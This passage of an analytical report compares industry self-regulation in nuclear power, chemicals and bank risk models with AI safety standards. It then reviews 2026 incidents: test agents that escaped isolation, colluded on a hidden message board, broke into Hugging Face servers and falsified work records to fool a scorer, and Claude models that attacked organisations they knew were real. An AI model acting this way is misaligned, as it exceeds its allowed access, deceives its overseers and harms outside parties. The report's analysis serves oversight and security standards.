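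The companies also share political risk. Three Mile Island halted the industry's growth in the United States for more than three decades, even for companies that had no part in the accident.

Shared liability has limits, however. A smaller version of the scheme existed in 1979 and did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. The companies' combined payments also stop at roughly $15 billion, plus a small surcharge, after which Congress decides whether to provide more relief. The scheme gives companies a reason to worry about each other's accidents, but it doesn't make them pay the full cost of the worst ones.

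American plants have far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and none has had another meltdown. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because the NRC was also inspecting every plant and there were no plants outside INPO for comparison. INPO's reports are confidential, so outsiders have difficulty judging its work. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned the rigour of some inspections and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. INPO's general inspections also did not prevent a series of coolant leaks, after which it introduced special reviews in 2003.

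### Value at risk and the loss it ignores

Banks use a measure called value at risk to estimate how much they could lose when market prices change. If a portfolio has a one-day 99% value at risk of $10 million, its owner should expect to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. The measure doesn't show how large the losses on those days could be.

The idea behind these models is older than 1994, when, according to Jeffery's *Taking exception*, J.P. Morgan invented them. *History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) notes that in 1980 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) based capital requirements on the losses a firm might suffer in a month, with 95% confidence. By 1993, a fair number of financial firms had their own versions.

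J.P. Morgan published its method, RiskMetrics, free of charge, as FX Markets' *Market Hails Morgan Release Of Risk Management System* reported. The free, well-documented method spread quickly. *Return to RiskMetrics*, from MSCI, which later took over the system, criticizes how people came to equate RiskMetrics with both value at risk and one particular way of calculating it.

The Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from major economies, decides how much capital banks should hold against losses. In 1993 it proposed a standard formula for trading risk. In April 1995 it agreed to let banks use their own models instead, a change that *Landmark development* calls a watershed in banking supervision. The rules that followed in January 1996 used a 99% value at risk over ten days, multiplied by at least three. The multiplier was meant to ensure that banks could survive severe or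 prolonged market movements. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* describes a dispute over it, with critics considering it arbitrary.

Multiplying a model's risk estimate doesn't help if the estimate is zero. Suppose a bank's portfolio has 1,000 equally likely outcomes, and it loses $100 million in eight of them and nothing in the rest. The bank avoids a loss in 99.2% of cases, so its 99% value at risk is zero and stays zero when multiplied by three.

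An alternative is to average the worst 2.5% of outcomes, which here means the worst 25. Eight of these lose $100 million and seventeen lose nothing, so the average is $800 million ÷ 25 = $32 million. This measure is called expected shortfall. Small changes to the example show how differently the two behave:

| Outcomes with a loss, out of 1,000 | Size of each loss | 99% value at risk | Average of the worst 2.5% |
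|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $100 million | 0 | $32 million |
| 8 | $1 billion | 0 | $320 million |
| 11 | $100 million | $100 million | $44 million |

Making the disaster ten times larger does not change value at risk, while three more bad outcomes raise it from zero to $100 million. A trader could therefore stay within a value-at-risk limit while taking bets that usually pay a little and very occasionally lose a fortune.

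After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Basel Committee proposed in 2012 to replace value at risk with expected shortfall, mainly because value at risk failed to capture extreme losses. It adopted the change in January 2016, twenty years after the original rules, and revised it in 2019. Several jurisdictions have since delayed implementing it. Supervisors still use value at risk to check banks' models because they can easily count how often losses exceed a stated figure.

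Expected shortfall still depends on which outcomes are in the model. If the bank's staff never imagined the eight bad ones, both measures would be zero. A company that relies on a shared list of AI threats to decide what to test has the same problem when a risk is missing from the list.

Consensus is not to blame for all of this. In one case, a single participant's objection prevented a weaker rule. Holton describes talks in the early 1990s between the Basel Committee and securities regulators about a common method. The talks failed because the chairman of the SEC refused to accept a formula that might have cut American securities firms' capital requirements by 70% or more.

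### What separated nuclear power from the others

| Condition | Offshore oil before 2010 | Chemicals, 1990–1996 | Nuclear power since 1979 | Bank trading after 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies share the cost of one member's disaster | Mainly through reputation | Mainly through reputation | Yes, through liability and political risk | Partly, because banks owe each other money |
| Outsiders or peers inspect | Regulators, with too little expertise | Not under the programme | Both INPO and the NRC | Supervisors review the models |
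| Poor performance has consequences | Few from API | Expulsion was possible but never used | Grades, insurance costs, possible shutdown | A higher multiplier if a model fails too often |
| Checks cover the rare disaster | Poorly | Some of the codes did, but nobody had to verify compliance | Yes, including simulated emergencies | Poorly, until expected shortfall |
| A recent disaster | A tanker spill in 1989, which was a different problem | Bhopal | Three Mile Island | The main crisis came later |

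Only nuclear power met all five conditions. The chemical industry had a recent disaster and a shared reputation, but apparently these weren't enough to make members improve faster than other firms. Banks had inspectors and penalties, but the standard measure left out losses that were rare enough, however large. Four cases can't show which condition matters most, and nuclear companies had other advantages, such as limited competition and few reactor designs.

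The US Navy also reformed after a disaster. It lost the submarine Thresher in 1963 with 129 people on board and set up a new safety programme within 54 days. The people responsible for safety under the programme are not those who manage costs and schedules. As of 2011, the Navy had not lost any submarine certified under it.

### Which conditions hold for AI companies?

If one AI company's model caused $5 billion of damage, its competitors would owe nothing and might even gain customers. But AI companies share a reputation, and the competitors would have reason to fear new laws, as nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island. King and Lenox warn, however, that an industry worried mainly about its reputation can try to change public opinion instead of fixing the problem.

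Outside inspection of AI companies is only beginning, with METR's reviews at Anthropic and the audits planned under the White House Accord and Illinois's law. None of these arrangements includes anything like INPO's closed meeting, where every chief executive learns how the others' plants performed.

AI developers face weaker sanctions than nuclear operators. State laws provide for fines, but an American AI developer doesn't need an operating licence as a reactor owner does, and no insurer can in effect keep it out of business. An AI version of INPO without a strong regulator behind it might therefore work more like Responsible Care in the 1990s.

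AI agents caused several serious incidents in 2026, but no disaster on the scale of Bhopal. Companies might respond to these incidents as the oil industry did to the Exxon Valdez spill, by protecting well against a repeat but doing little to prevent anything else.

AI developers could already learn from the banks' mistake. A company may report that its model misbehaves in 0.8% of tests, but that figure would be the same whether the model told small lies or sabotaged the company's safety research. Reporting the worst behaviour separately would show the difference.

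The nuclear comparison fails in several ways:

- **Competition.** Nuclear companies can lend each other inspectors because they have few secrets to protect. If OpenAI's engineers inspected Anthropic, they would see research that Anthropic withheld even from readers of METR's report. Independent inspectors would be more practical.
- **Speed.** A reactor runs for decades on a known design, so inspectors can learn from thousands of years of combined operation. AI companies replace their leading models within months.
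- **Reach.** The NRC can close every commercial reactor in the United States. It is much harder to withdraw a model that people have downloaded, or to inspect a developer in a country that doesn't cooperate.
- **Deception.** Plant employees may behave better when inspectors are present, but the reactor itself doesn't. A misaligned model might recognise an inspection and behave well until it was over, so a good result in a simulated emergency would be less reassuring than it is for a control-room crew.

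Nuclear companies founded INPO after an accident that released little radiation and left them free to reform. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, they might not get a chance to reform afterward. AI companies would therefore need to create inspections and sanctions without waiting for the kind of disaster that persuaded companies in other industries to accept them.

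## Would the shared standards have covered the agent incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers without any human telling them to. OWASP's list of agent risks has an entry for this kind of event, and CoSAI's list has several entries that each cover part of it. Most of the controls on the two lists would have helped. But OpenAI already used some of them, and its staff had seen warning signs for weeks without recognising how serious they were.

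### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It described an intrusion that a system of AI agents had carried out from start to finish. The company didn't say then whose agents they were, but five days later OpenAI said they were its own.

OpenAI published a fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had been measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. Instead, agents exchanged messages through a shared service, reached the internet, and looked for help with their tasks on other companies' systems. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report released with the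 account. They also gained control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of this.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

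OpenAI and METR explain the motive a little differently. OpenAI says a primary motive was to find solutions to the test. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many of them already had a way to produce the right answers. The agents expected the scorer to check both their answers and how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the method, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

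Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents. This is misalignment under Google DeepMind's classification, because the agents knowingly acted against their developer's intent. They were trying to get a passing score, so the label doesn't imply that they had a larger aim of their own. A few refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

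METR spent only six days on site for its inquiry, relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. All the evidence on that question comes from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The six runs made up three incidents. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment.

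The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then reasoned its way back to believing that the target was simulated. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three isolated cases.

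These incidents are harder to classify than OpenAI's. In Google DeepMind's terms, a model that attacks a real company because it sincerely believes the company is fictional has made a mistake. That explanation fits less well once the model realizes the company is real. In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

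By then Anthropic was also considering a case that Britain's AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. This new evidence may explain the change. Still, if a developer needs a month to decide whether its own model was misaligned, a company that must label an incident "security" or "safety" on the first day will often choose the wrong label.

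### The attacker on each list

For Hugging Face, the attacker was an outsider who exploited software flaws and exposed credentials. Ordinary security frameworks cover such attacks, whether or not the outsider is human. OpenAI was in a different position because the attacker was its own model, working on the company's computers with access the company had given it.

The latest copy of CoSAI's table examined here dates from June 2026 and OWASP's list from December 2025, so both predate the break-in. The closest entry in CoSAI's table is Rogue Actions, but neither cause in Google's original entry fits the agents that started the message board. Nobody had manipulated them, and they hadn't simply misread their task.

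The agents that joined later are a harder case, because other agents urged them on. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to attack an outside company until another agent posted an approval it had no authority to give. CoSAI could call that manipulation, and it would probably count as goal hijacking under Cisco's taxonomy. But the manipulator was another of OpenAI's agents, so tracing the hijacking to its source would still lead to misalignment.

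Other entries in CoSAI's table cover parts of the incident. Insecure Integrated Component covers the flaws in the shared service, but not why the agents looked for flaws. Evaluation and Benchmark Manipulation matches the incident in name, but protecting files from alteration doesn't stop an agent from studying the scorer. Runaway Agent Tool Loops would apply to agents that kept working on impossible tasks. A company could list the incident under all of these without recording that its model had knowingly exceeded its instructions.

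OWASP's Rogue Agents entry fits the whole event, since it includes misaligned agents and treats them as insiders. The match isn't perfect, because OWASP attributes cases without an attacker to "behavioural drift", which suggests that an agent has changed since deployment. OpenAI found that the tendency to cheat had grown during training, so a monitor that compared the agents with their own earlier behaviour might have detected nothing unusual.

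The controls on the two lists are mostly sensible, and OpenAI had some of them in place:

| Control | Where it appears | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Both lists | OpenAI restricted network access, but agents exploited unknown flaws in a service they were allowed to use |
| Approval of risky actions | CoSAI | Impractical for people to do with tens of thousands of agents; OpenAI wasn't using the automatic reviewer it offers customers |
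| Logs and monitoring | Both lists | OpenAI recorded the agents' reasoning, but its automated monitors did not cover these tests |
| Red teaming | Both lists | OpenAI had tested the isolation and missed the flaws |
| A limit on how long an agent works | CoSAI | Very generous for some agents, because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' maximum ability |

The missing controls might well have stopped the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Both figures come from OpenAI, which had improved its monitors using lessons from the incident, so they probably overstate somewhat how well the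 controls would have worked.

OpenAI had left out many of these safeguards to learn what the models could do without them. CoSAI's and OWASP's lists are mainly for organisations that deploy agents, and the July test involved no customer or product. A developer could therefore have followed CoSAI's advice on every agent it sold and still have run this test as OpenAI did.

### Do security standards need to name misalignment?

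One view is that isolation and limited permissions work whatever the source of an agent's behaviour. Anthropic's three incidents are good evidence for this, because a properly closed connection would have prevented all of them, whatever the models believed about their targets. Closing a connection is also much quicker than explaining a model's conduct, which Anthropic was still trying to do at the end of August.

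The Hugging Face case supports the same view, although the agents did get out of an isolated environment. Its isolation depended too much on one shared service that could reach the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever", and that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. Its main remedy is to add independent layers, so that an agent would have to defeat several at once. These layers would also slow down a human intruder, and a security engineer could justify each of them without taking a position on models' goals.

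Isolation is less useful when an agent's job requires internet access. The British testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 that access, and companies do the same with agents that book travel or write to suppliers. Protection then depends on monitoring, narrow permissions and the model's own tendency to stay within its instructions.

The opposing view is that leaving misalignment out of a standard changes whom its readers trust, what they test, and how serious they think a failure is. The incident supports all three claims, but to different degrees.

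OpenAI says it designed its isolation to guard against uncontrolled network traffic, forbidden destinations and poor records of what a model did online. It doesn't name the risk of separate agents working together against the controls. Many agents shared one credential for the service that supplied their software, which is a reasonable shortcut if all they do is install packages. A designer who had listed the agents as adversaries would have been more likely to ask what they could do together with that credential. METR also found that some agents tried to falsify records of their own work, apparently to mislead the automated scorer. The logging that CoSAI recommends is much less useful if the agent can alter the log.

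OpenAI had been testing whether its models could break into software, but not how readily they would break into systems outside the exercise. It created a test for that afterwards. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task is solvable, and to have the model try to escape from the test environment under close supervision before the real test begins. It also wants prompts to forbid internet access, since a prompt that only says there is none may be wrong.

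The evidence on severity is the most persuasive, because OpenAI had several chances to stop:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the shared service. It removed their access, blocked the flaws it knew of and rebuilt the service.
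- On 7 July, it resumed the tests. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

The July repair would have been a normal response to a human intruder, since closing the hole and cancelling the credentials usually keeps the intruder out. But in this case OpenAI started the same model again on the same test. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is adding a procedure for misalignment to its incident plan, with rules on which teams must respond and who can stop a run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

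Security controls also don't deal with the cause. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating and for probing its surroundings. Anthropic tested a similar explanation by training a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than the same model had before this training, and more than several models Anthropic has released. The experiment doesn't prove what caused the July incidents, and Anthropic says that cheating is unlikely to be the only cause. But it makes training an obvious thing to investigate, and CoSAI assigns none of its specific controls for Rogue Actions to the company that trains the model.

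One more entry in a standard would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had already named the threat in its Preparedness Framework, though without a trigger for action. It was also monitoring the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests. An entry with a duty to stop might have done more. An entry in a shared list would probably matter more to a company that has security staff but nobody who works on misalignment.

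A security team can name model escape as a threat without departing much from its usual work. Anthropic now says its security staff must defend against its own models breaking out of its systems, as well as against the theft of model weights.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance and SAFE

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure. It grew from about two dozen member organisations to more than 120 in a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined.

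On 4 August, members published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential system for reporting security incidents, misbehaviour by agents, and near misses. Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA, Red Hat and Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, led the drafting. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares the idea to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation and says that the aim is learning, without blame or enforcement. Joining would be voluntary, but Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participants would have to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records. Cybersecurity Dive gives the proposed deadlines:

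| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of data | 72 hours |
| Report the incident to the exchange | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary report | 30 days, subject to security, legal and investigative limits |

SAFE would cover the Hugging Face incident without anyone having to decide first whether it was an attack, a fault or misalignment. Its reviews would examine the model, its safeguards, the monitoring, the surrounding software and the people involved. For agents that reach real systems by accident, THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the draft suggests blocking network traffic by default, checking isolation independently, and stopping agents automatically when it is unclear what they may do. These measures are similar to those OpenAI and Anthropic adopted after their own incidents.

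These suggestions concern controls, though, and the exchange's stated purpose is to find controls that keep failing. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to also ask what motives drove an agent's behaviour and how training produced them. SAFE's reviews could include that question, since they cover the model. But only the developer has the training records, and OpenAI and Anthropic aren't members. If SAFE had existed in July with its present membership, it would have received Hugging Face's account but had no right to OpenAI's.

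Near-miss reports may be the most valuable part of the proposal and the hardest to collect. OpenAI's alert of 27 June was a near miss, and a report on it might have warned other developers. But staff can report a near miss only if they recognise it as one, and the people on call had decided the test could continue.

The Alliance also has a stake in defending open models. Its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, calls them "foundational to secure AI" because defenders can inspect them, adapt them and run them on their own computers. Red Hat likewise argues that proprietary models caused the problem in July and that open-weight models were critical to resolving it. The stake is also commercial, since Hugging Face hosts open models and NVIDIA sells chips to the many companies that run them.

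None of that makes the argument wrong, and a defender does benefit during an attack from a model that no supplier can switch off. The interest could still affect which lessons SAFE draws. An incident review might find that the developer should have monitored the model's reasoning, or should withdraw the model. A company that serves a model from its own computers can do both, but neither is possible once people have downloaded the weights. Members who promote open models might be slow to recommend such measures. The draft tries to guard against this by applying the same process to open and proprietary systems and by proposing independent governance, so that no vendor or part of the industry controls the findings.

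In early September, the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The move partly addresses the reservations Vaughan-Nichols (2026) expressed in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* about a consortium directed largely by one side. SAFE was still a request for comments at that point.

It is unclear whether CoSAI or OWASP has revised its list in response to the July incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic could propose an entry on misaligned agents, supported by transcripts from their own tests. CoSAI would be a good first place to propose it, because it has the members that SAFE lacks and lists employees of Anthropic and IBM as co-chairs of its technical steering committee.
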